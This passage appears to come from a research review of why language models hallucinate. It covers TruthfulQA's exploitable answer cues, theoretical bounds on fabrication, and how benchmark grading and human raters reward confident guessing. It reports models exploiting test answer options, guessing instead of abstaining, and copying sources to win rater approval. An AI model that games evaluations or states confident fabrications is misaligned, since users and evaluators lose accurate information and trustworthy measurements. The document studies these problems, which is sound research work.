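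The new version also contains clues to the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on half of the answer pairs, without the questions, and it picked the right answer 83 percent of the time on the other half. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reached 68.9 percent using only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and how often it hedges or negates. Negation matters most of the six. According to the paper's project page, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, against 6 percent of the false ones. This difference is partly legitimate, because "no" is often the right answer to a question about a myth. Namjoo and colleagues also released a subset of 476 pairs on which the six features do barely better than chance.

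These experiments show that a model could pass the test by using the style of the answers, but they don't show that any particular model does. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, finds that today's reasoning models are especially good at exploiting answer options, which gives some reason for concern. The scores in the table above aren't affected, because they come from free-form answers that people graded.

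It is hard to say how well current models do on TruthfulQA. In January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the strongest model Evans and colleagues tested on the two-option version, and they judged it probably close to human level. The best score on the LLM Stats *TruthfulQA Leaderboard* is 77.5 percent, for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. Namjoo and colleagues report that the leaderboard's best score in May 2026 was 66.9 percent, for IBM's Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, which the leaderboard lists second. It includes 17 models with published sizes and none of the leading commercial systems, so it is weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 perform. Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* rates the original multiple-choice form as not yet saturated, but that rating is based on 150 models from an older leaderboard.

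A new model's high score on TruthfulQA would be hard to interpret, because *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence that the test has leaked into training data. Newer tests try to guard against this. For example, Google DeepMind's FACTS suite (December 2025) keeps some of its questions private.

### Popular myths and invented details

An imitative falsehood is a false claim that people have already written, usually many times, and that the model repeats. In fabrication, the model never learned the detail and supplies a plausible substitute. For example, DeepSeek-V3 can give 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday without anyone having written that he was born on that date.

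The two kinds of error can behave differently when someone repeats the question. GPT-3 kept answering that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, while DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts. The errors also need different remedies. A model would probably learn the right birthday if it read it often enough, but a model that has read the truth about goldfish may still repeat the myth if it has read the myth more often.

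Counting only right and wrong answers can hide this difference. *HACK* (2025), for example, collects six answers to each question and treats a model that never answers correctly as lacking the knowledge. It would therefore classify a model that repeats one myth six times the same way as a model that invents six different names.

TruthfulQA mostly measures imitative falsehoods. Lin and colleagues collected its false reference answers by searching the web for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories about each topic. An invented court case or journal article has usually never appeared anywhere before, so TruthfulQA scores are weak evidence about whether low-scoring base models invented sources or whether high-scoring models today have stopped. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) similarly notes that a model can avoid common myths and still fabricate facts when it writes freely.

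*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence that base models invented credentials. The researchers set up a chat in which GPT-3 played a helpful assistant, and asked it about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University. GPT-3 described him as a former Go champion who had chaired conferences and won prizes, and gave a year for each. Cho identified the false statements in the answer. This is a single example, but GPT-3 had no popular myth about Cho's career to repeat.

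### Long answers and dialogue

Shuster and colleagues also measured how often a chat system made such errors. They fine-tuned BART, the pretrained model that Cao, Dong and Cheung had studied as a summarizer, on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker can consult Wikipedia. Members of their own laboratory judged 100 replies from each system tested, on topics absent from the training conversations. They found something false or muddled in 68.2 percent of BART's replies. According to one reply, the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams.

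They then added retrieval, in which the system searches Wikipedia and reads the passages it finds before replying. The rate fell from 68.2 percent to between 7.9 and 21.5 percent, depending on the design. Retrieving more passages could raise the rate again. In the best system, it rose from 7.9 percent with five passages to 19.8 percent with 25. The sample is small and the judges were not independent of the researchers, but the drop after adding retrieval is too large for either to explain.

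A system can also retrieve passages and then ignore them, as Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) found in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They built a system that retrieved Wikipedia passages and wrote paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and it topped the public leaderboard. When they replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia, the ROUGE score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. People who compared the two sets of answers preferred those based on the retrieved passages 40 percent of the time and those based on random passages 33 percent of the time. With a setting that made the wording more varied, they preferred the answers based on random passages, 37 percent to 31 percent.

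The answers were still fluent. One answer to why almost all boats are white claimed that many boats have "an airbreathing function" that helps them stay afloat, and that this is useful "if you're a pirate". It ended with a Reddit-style "Edit:" that agreed with other answers, which did not exist.

Krishna and colleagues suggest two reasons why the system ignored its sources. At least 81 percent of the test questions had a near-duplicate in the training set, so it could often rely on memory. The Reddit users' answers also had little in common with the retrieved passages, so training did little to teach the system to use them. The second reason resembles the problem with XSum, where journalists' summaries contained details missing from the articles. It may also explain why retrieval worked better for Shuster and colleagues, who used Wizard of Wikipedia, where about three quarters of the human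 replies draw at least partly on the passage the speaker was given.

Krishna and colleagues did not measure how many of the answers were false, and their raters might have struggled to do so. Most of the raters were computer science students, who said they often did not know enough about history or biology to judge correctness and found long answers tiring to compare.

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, examined the human conversations that such models learn from. Two linguists compared replies with the passage each speaker was supposed to use. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 62 percent of the replies contained something the passage did not support, and in two other datasets the figures were 66.5 and 63.9 percent. These percentages measure faithfulness to the passage rather than truth. More than half of the hallucinations were opinions,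 feelings or personal experiences, such as a speaker's fondness for a film, which are normal in conversation and may well be true.

A chat model that imitates such replies will also claim experiences it never had. When fine-tuned on each dataset separately, GPT-2 went beyond the passage or ignored it in 79 to 82 percent of its replies, compared with 62 to 67 percent for people. A BART-based model also did worse than people on all three datasets. Dziri and colleagues call this increase over the human rate amplification. It came from imitation here, since none of these models had preference training. They suspect several causes, including errors that build on earlier errors within a reply and the random sampling of words, but did not test them separately.

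A third model, trained to stay close to the passage, reduced the rate on Wizard of Wikipedia to 36 percent, largely by copying. 42 percent of its replies were faithful to the passage but did not fit the conversation.

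## Theoretical arguments for why models state falsehoods and why training may reward guessing

The systems described so far made things up without any preference training, so an explanation of hallucination has to start before RLHF. One argument is that a model that predicts text well will produce some plausible falsehoods. Another is that a model that imitates knowledgeable writers learns to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answer. Two further arguments, which are compatible with these, concern rewards. Tests graded only as right or wrong give no credit for "I don't know", and people who can't check an answer may prefer a confident one.

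### Why good predictors of text produce falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, which is useful when a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program uses such predictions to write new sentences about what people ate, most will be false, because far more false sentences of this kind are possible than true ones.

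Kalai and Vempala's result holds even when every training document is true. They assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule connects them. For example, knowing what a thousand other people ate doesn't help anyone work out what Wilkins ate. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic, so this argument gives no reason to expect wrong sums.

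The rate of falsehoods depends on how many facts the training text lacks. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this by counting the facts that appear in the text exactly once. This works because, if we remove one document at random, the remaining documents lack its fact only if that fact appeared once. So if 20 percent of the documents contain a fact found nowhere else in the collection, about 20 percent of further documents would contain a fact that the collection lacks.

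Kalai and Vempala prove that, with 99 percent probability over the choice of training documents,

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300·F/H − 7/√n

where S is the share of training facts that appear once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false ones and n is the number of documents. M measures miscalibration. In a calibrated model, statements that the model writes once in a million times each make up, on average, a millionth of real text. If half of all posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it writes.

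The bound concerns errors about facts that never appeared in the training data. Facts that appeared once are used only to estimate how many never appeared, so the bound would still hold if a model memorized every fact that appeared once.

The bound is useless for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term 300·F/H is 300/364, or about 0.82, which cancels any realistic value of S. Kalai and Vempala's version also doesn't include questions or let the model abstain. Later work by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang removes all three limits.

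### The "Is it valid?" problem

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an apparently easier task, which is to look at a finished text and decide whether it is valid. Half of the test examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The error rate on this task, err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), limits how well the model can write:

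err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. For all the texts that the model rates above the threshold, δ compares their total probability under the model with their share of the training text.

Suppose that someone asks for the birthday of a person whose birthday never appeared in training, and that real text about this person would always give the true date. There are 364 false answers and two valid ones, the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. The table gives the bound for three imaginary models, assuming the person was not born on 3 July.

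| Model's answer | False answers | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every date equally often | 99.7% | 1.000 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 1.000 | 1 | none |
| Always 3 July | 100% | 1.003 | 1 | none |

The model that spreads its answers gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the true one. Because the true date makes up half of the test, err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is very close to the real rate.

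The model that always abstains has the same err_iiv but never states a falsehood. The theorem allows this because the model puts all its probability on "I don't know", which real text about this person never contains, so δ is 1. The model is therefore a poor predictor of text, and the theorem guarantees errors only for good predictors. The model that always answers 3 July is an equally poor predictor and is always wrong, so a miscalibrated model can still make errors even though the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

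The proof splits the texts at the threshold. Above it, each false text that the classifier accepts counts for 1/(2|E|) in the validity test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Below it are the valid texts that the classifier wrongly rejects. The total probability the model assigns to texts below the threshold differs from their total probability in real text by no more than δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total there, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must fall on errors.

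Pretraining should make δ small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would make the training text more likely and so lower the loss. A large model can easily make this adjustment, so training should already have made it. A small δ is a weak condition, since even a model that gives every possible text the same probability meets it.

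### The 20 percent example

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on a base model's error rate. The bound is roughly the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data. If 20 percent of birthday statements are singletons, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong.

The exact guarantee is slightly lower. With 99 percent probability,

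err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the two correction terms are each about half a percentage point, so a model with δ = 0 errs at least 18.9 percent of the time. With a million examples, the guarantee falls to 7.7 percent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure that memorizes every date it has seen and picks at random for everyone else. With a billion examples, it has an error rate of at most about 20 percent, so the bound can hardly be improved.

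The 20 percent is a share of statements, not people. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 birthday statements, of which 200 concern people mentioned once and 800 concern 40 celebrities mentioned 20 times each. Five sixths of the people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20 percent. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them. Users who mostly ask about obscure people will see more errors.

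The other assumptions mostly make the model's task easier. They are that the training text contains no errors, that it already consists of questions and answers like those the model will face, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real data is messier in all three respects, which should add errors. The exception is the assumption that facts are arbitrary, which makes the task harder because real facts usually follow some pattern. Someone called Noelle is perhaps a little more likely to have been born in December, and a model that has learned this can do slightly better than the bound.

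### Errors that the singleton bound doesn't explain

The bound does not explain invented references well. Authors, publishers and indexes all repeat the titles of published work, so few titles should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical need for a model to invent them. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, because a model has to store much more than titles. If this is right, looking titles up in a database would help even if the database contained only the training data.

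Kalai and colleagues cover such cases under "poor models". Their simplest example is an old kind of language model that chooses each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" and is wrong at least half the time. A modern example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. V3 wasn't missing a fact, but language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count.

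Predicting one word at a time is not the cause either. Any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-word predictions, so a model that generated documents all at once would be subject to the same bound if it fitted the training text equally well.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They assume that true statements are rare among possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these conditions, a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data does not help as long as it keeps innovating. The second assumption is strong because it excludes areas such as arithmetic, where a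 model can write true statements that nobody has written before. The result therefore applies to facts such as what someone ate for lunch or when they were born, but not to everything a model might say.

Some theorists go further and call hallucination inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list all possible models and construct a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's output on the first question, from the second model's on the second, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one question. But the proof doesn't show how often a model errs on questions people ask, and it counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers (such as the chemical symbol for gold)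 that says "I don't know" to everything else. The program is very limited, but it never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

### Imitating people who know more than the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could make a model hallucinate more even if every example answer is true. Leo Gao made this argument in December 2021, as did OpenAI co-founder John Schulman in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. The person who writes an example answer uses their own knowledge. If the model lacks that knowledge, it can't learn to answer from memory or from a source, as the writer did, and can only learn to give a definite answer to that kind of question.

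Suppose a contractor correctly writes the birthday of a little-known chemist. A model that has never seen the date and gives each day a probability of 1/365 has a loss of 5.9 (the natural logarithm of 365). If it instead reserves half of its probability for "I don't know", its loss is 6.6. Training therefore pushes it to stop reserving probability for abstention, although one correct date doesn't help it predict anyone else's birthday. The XSum summarizers similarly learned to supply years that only the journalists knew.

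Conversely, a contractor who writes "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered teaches it to withhold what it has learned. Contractors can't see what a model has learned, so they can't match their answers to it. In theory, they could put everything they know about a question into the prompt, but this isn't feasible.

Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind described a related problem in October 2021 that they called delusion. A model that imitates an expert can treat its own output as evidence. People who wrote a date in its training text usually had grounds for it, so after the model writes a date itself, it continues as though someone with such grounds had written it, and may add a matching birthplace and school. They propose training the model to treat its own words as actions, which provide no evidence about the world.

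On the imitation view, reinforcement learning could fix hallucination, because the model generates its own answers and the reward can depend on whether they are right. If the model has some internal signal of whether it has learned a fact, as Schulman believed (the evidence comes later), then a reward that is positive for right answers, zero for abstentions and negative for errors teaches it to use that signal. In a 2023 note on why RLHF works, Yoav Goldberg listed this effect on hallucination as one of three possible reasons. Another was that reinforcement learning can penalize the model's bad answers, while SFT only shows it good ones.

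How well training reduces hallucination depends on the reward. Raters record which answer they prefer, but not by how much or why, and Schulman thought the reward would have to penalize invention more heavily. He also suggested asking the model to retrieve its sources. Neither measure helps much if raters can't recognize an invented claim.

The imitation argument explains why SFT might make hallucination more common, but it can't explain where hallucination began, because GPT-3 invented a career for Kyunghyun Cho without any SFT. SFT comes before preference training, so any failure it adds counts as inherited relative to RLHF.

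### Guessing on right-or-wrong tests

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different expansion. All three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, although they had been through every stage of training.

Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a 1 percent chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right and scores 64, with no penalty for its 36 false statements.

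The remedy is to penalize errors. Say a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t/(1−t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model that has a probability p of being right expects to earn

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering pays.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
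|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2.) Some exams use such penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Giving t points for abstaining and zero for an error creates the same incentive.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some hallucinations, so a made-up answer can still score higher than "I don't know".

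They also compared o4-mini, which rarely abstains, with GPT-5-mini, which often does, on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent of the questions correctly and 20.8 percent incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent incorrectly. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2, both below the 0 that a program would score by always abstaining.

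Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, a method they call an open rubric. When the rule counted only right answers, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. It got 21.8 percent right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2 percent, but its errors rose to 76.7 percent. Much of the difference between the two models therefore came from how readily they guessed, which one sentence of instructions could change.

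A further experiment tested whether scoring models on accuracy discourages a fix for hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, from 49 to 36 percent for Grok 4 and from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. With a penalty of 1 per error, all four scored higher with the fix.

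With open rubrics, the fix improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is less impressive because, when their answers disagreed, the models picked the better of the two instead of abstaining, which is a different fix. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the fix even though they had been given the scoring rule, so they were too confident in their guesses.

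The arithmetic is beyond dispute, and Kalai and colleagues call their proof trivial. It is harder to show that tests affect training. A benchmark score usually isn't part of the training loss, but it affects the model because developers choose the data, methods and versions that score best. This route is plausible, and the experiment with the four models shows that an accuracy score would count against a useful fix, but it does not show that any developer rejected one for that reason. The effect is direct if a developer uses right-or-wrong grading as the reward in reinforcement learning.

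Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main tests are scored, because they don't expect a few extra hallucination tests to help while the main ones reward lucky guesses. But users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a model that abstains well under a stated rule may still guess in ordinary use.

### Raters who can't check an answer

Benchmarks have an answer key and catch nearly every error, but most give no credit for abstaining. Human raters may well appreciate "I don't know", but they have no answer key. If they can't tell that a confident answer is false, they may reward it as if it were true.

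Consider an illustration with invented numbers. A confident answer has a 0.3 probability of being right. It earns 1 if it is right or if the rater misses the error, and −1 if the rater catches the error. Abstaining earns 0.5. If raters catch a share c of the errors, the average reward for the confident answer is

0.3 + 0.7 · [(1 − c) − c] = 1 − 1.4c

which is more than 0.5 when c is less than 0.5/1.4, or about 36 percent. Raters who catch one error in five give guesses an average of 0.72, so guessing wins. Raters who catch three in five give 0.16, and abstaining wins.

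The break-even point depends on how likely a guess is to be right. If the chance is only 0.1, guessing has the higher expected reward when raters catch fewer than 28 percent of errors. At 0.6, the threshold is 63 percent. Above 0.75, guessing has the higher expected reward even if raters catch every error, as it should under these rewards. Rewarding guesses is therefore not always a fault, but it becomes a problem when raters miss so many errors that poor guesses are rewarded as much as good ones.

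Small differences in reward can change behavior a lot, so preference training can amplify or suppress guessing depending on the raters. Under the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(reward difference/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model has learned only the average reward for each kind of answer. If raters catch one error in five, guessing earns 0.22 more than abstaining, and the odds of guessing over abstaining become nine times as high. If raters catch three in five, guessing earns 0.34 less, and the odds fall to a thirtieth of what they were.

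DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, takes this argument to its extreme. He holds that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so under RLHF "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in training pulls the model towards the truth. In the illustration, this is true only if raters catch no errors. A true answer earns 1 and a false one earns 1 − 2c on average, so even careless raters favor the truth somewhat. OpenAI also instructed its contractors to consider truthfulness.

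DeVilling asserts that the raters are biased but does not measure the bias. His examples also don't isolate the effect of RLHF. One chatbot, with no access to a clock, said it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo, and another wrote code for a library that does not exist. A base model could do the same, since in ordinary text people answer such questions with a time or a piece of code.

He is more persuasive on the difference between a model's internal confidence and its wording. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, a reader cannot tell which 15 are wrong. Raters who prefer flat statements could cause this problem without adding any false answers.

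Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that changing the size of the rewards won't reliably fix hallucination. They treat a model as an agent that chooses the best action according to its beliefs about how feedback works. If the agent confuses approval with accuracy, hallucinating can be its best choice, and the resulting feedback confirms the mistaken belief. They conclude that developers need to change the agent's beliefs.

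The simple illustration above gives the opposite result. If raters catch only one error in five, raising the penalty for a caught error from 1 to anything above 2.6 makes abstaining the better choice. Which result applies depends on whether training works like an agent revising its beliefs about its raters. PPO doesn't require such beliefs, so the analysis by Xu and colleagues needs separate evidence that models form them.

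### Evidence that would count against each argument

The pretraining argument predicts that base models err more on facts that the training text rarely or never mentions, such as obscure birthdays, than on facts it often repeats, such as capital cities. A well-calibrated base model with an error rate far below the singleton rate would show that the theorem's assumptions don't fit real models, though it wouldn't refute the theorem itself. Kalai and colleagues report that a 2026 empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the predicted relationship.

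To test the imitation argument, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of a base model on true answers, one on facts the model has already learned and the other on facts new to it. The copy trained on new facts should give more false answers to unrelated questions. If both sets of facts had the same effect, the argument would fail. The proposed cure is reinforcement learning with a reward that detects errors, which should lead to fewer false answers than the SFT model gives. If a reward that ignored truth worked just as well, that would cast doubt on the explanation for the cure.

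Testing the grading argument requires two training runs from the same SFT model, one rewarded only for right answers and the other also penalized for errors. If the argument is right, the model trained without the penalty should abstain less and make more errors. Existing models abstain more when a prompt states a higher confidence threshold for answering, but this shows only that they can follow the instruction, not that accuracy scores caused their usual tendency to guess.

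Testing the argument about rater incentives requires comparing two groups of raters who judge the same answers, one with enough time and sources to check them and one without. If the argument is right, the second group will favor confident errors over abstentions more often, and a model trained on its choices will guess more. The argument would be wrong if raters who can't check an answer prefer "I don't know".

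Explanations of guessing based on benchmark grading and on rater error predict different results for questions that raters can easily check but where the benchmark gives no credit for abstaining. Guessing on these questions should persist if developers' choices follow the benchmark, but fade if the cause is errors that raters miss.

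## False statements counted before and after preference training

Several teams have counted false statements before and after preference training. Some found an increase and others a decrease, partly because they define "before" differently.

### Summaries that became accurate by copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues made the earliest of these counts in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and CNN/Daily Mail articles. Raters chose the best of four summaries, and the reward model learned from 60,000 such ratings. One copy of GPT-2 had preference training directly after pretraining, another had only SFT on human-written summaries, and a third had SFT followed by preference training.

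To test faithfulness, the researchers then read summaries of 30 posts and 30 articles and counted those that stated only what the source supported.

| Training after pretraining | Accurate, Reddit posts | Accurate, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Preference training alone | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| SFT, then preference training | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

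Preference training removed most of the unfaithful summaries when it was applied directly to the base model. Developers usually apply it after SFT, where it increased the number of accurate summaries by three in one set and one in the other. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

The model that skipped SFT hallucinated less because it copied from the source, not because it had learned to paraphrase faithfully. It copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news, compared with 6 and 30 percent for the model that had SFT first. A sentence copied from an article usually stays true to it, while models that reworded the text were more likely to swap names or merge unrelated sentences. For example, one article said that a solar-powered plane's overnight stop in China had stretched to two and a half weeks. The copying model reproduced that sentence,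 while the base model wrote "two weeks".

This is partly because raters were instructed to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying. The base model already copied occasionally, and its copied summaries were accurate, so the reward reinforced copying. In the news summaries, the share that opened with the article's first three words rose from 10.4 to 77.6 percent, which fits the reweighting formula.

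But the raters also preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones, on 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked whether a summary copied the source, which is much faster than checking its accuracy. Such raters reward accuracy only when the accurate summary is also the one that copies.

How the researchers collected ratings also mattered. In another run, raters judged only summaries by the original GPT-2, not summaries by the model as it changed during training. The resulting model often gave inaccurate summaries, even though the number of ratings was the same.

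### Closer work with raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix the problem with the raters by giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and regularly telling them how well they were doing. Raters and researchers then agreed on 77 percent of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 percent).

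The models had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters and started preference training from an SFT model, so the comparison is close to the one we need. Raters scored each summary's accuracy from 1 to 7, based on how well the Reddit post supported its statements. The preference-trained models scored higher on accuracy than the SFT models, but their largest gain was in coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary included.

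Copying doesn't explain the gain in the larger model. Stiennon and colleagues measured what percentage of a summary's word pairs also appeared, in the same order, in the post. After preference training, this overlap fell slightly for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, from 48.9 to 46.0 percent, and rose for the smaller model, from 49.0 to 53.3 percent.

In one post, a woman with two jobs had forgotten to tell one boss about her schedule at the other, so she got no shifts that week. The SFT model wrote that she had "been scheduled for the wrong week", and its summary scored 5 for accuracy. The preference-trained model correctly wrote that she was not scheduled, and its summary scored 7.

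These raters could check each claim against the post. They also penalized additions in human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 news articles for which raters strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary. In 10 of the 20, the reference contained information that was not in the article. SFT on such references would teach a model to add unsupported details, as it did with XSum, while these raters' choices would discourage it.

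But raters did not always put accuracy first. A woman planning her wedding wrote that shopping for a dress might make her cry about her absent mother in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not written, but it also covered her trouble with the bridal party. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how often raters make this choice.

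The favorable result has two limits. First, the SFT models imitated summaries by ordinary Reddit users, and collecting a comparable amount of carefully written examples would have cost too much. Better examples might have produced some of the same gain without preference training. Second, pushing a model much harder towards a high reward made its summaries worse, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

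### InstructGPT and the choice of baseline

InstructGPT, which made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks with a supplied text (21 against 41 percent), seems to give a much simpler result. The chart by Ouyang and colleagues also has a bar for the SFT model, however, and that bar is the lowest. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a summary of the same work for a general audience, gives the numbers:

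| Model | Outputs with made-up information |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| SFT | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% |

InstructGPT's rate is 17.2 percent in one document and 21 percent in the other. Neither document explains the difference, but the SFT model has the lowest rate whichever figure is used.

InstructGPT's fabrication rate was less than half of GPT-3's but more than double the SFT model's. Replacing GPT-3 with InstructGPT would therefore reduce fabrications, even though preference training itself amplified a failure inherited from the SFT model.

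That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because preference training began from a slightly different model than the SFT model in the chart. The model in the chart had gone through the contractors' example answers 16 times. The models that entered reinforcement learning had gone through them only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in, and Ouyang and colleagues don't report a hallucination rate for them. If that rate was well above 7.8 percent, preference training increased hallucination by less than the chart suggests.

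The researchers also pooled the results for three model sizes in the main chart because they had too little data to show each size separately. An average of 17 percent could come from rates of 30, 14 and 7 percent for the small, medium and large models. In that case, preference training might not have harmed the largest model, which is the one most people mean by InstructGPT.

Length could also matter, since contractors gave each output a single yes or no for hallucination. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model wrote very short or broken responses. If it did the same here, its low hallucination rate would be partly due to its short responses.

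Even with these reservations, the chart is the most direct evidence so far that preference training can undo part of an improvement made by SFT. It also seems to conflict with the results of Stiennon and colleagues, whose models became more faithful after preference training. The difference in what raters judged probably explains some of the conflict. Stiennon's raters judged only summaries, while InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to all kinds of requests, of which summarization, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up less than 9 percent. Most of the other requests called for new material, such as stories or ideas. A reward model that learned to give fuller answers higher scores on those tasks could have done the same with summaries, where extra material is a fault.

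Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the SFT model's in about 73 percent of comparisons, even though InstructGPT made up more. The comparisons covered every kind of request, so they don't show that anyone liked the fabrications.

### TruthfulQA after preference training

On TruthfulQA, the same training had the opposite effect. The table gives the scores that Ouyang and colleagues report for the largest models. The "warning" columns give scores with the original TruthfulQA study's helpful prompt, which warns against common myths.

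| Model (175 billion parameters) | True | True and informative | True, with warning | True and informative, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| Preference training without pretraining text | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT (with pretraining text) | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

Without the warning, SFT raised the share of true answers by 23 percentage points but the share that were both true and informative by only 2. It mostly replaced falsehoods with answers that said little. Preference training then raised the share of true and informative answers from 27.1 to 75.2 percent. In the version without pretraining text, the smaller models also improved, from 25.3 to 57.4 percent at 6 billion parameters and from 26.7 to 52.4 percent at 1.3 billion.

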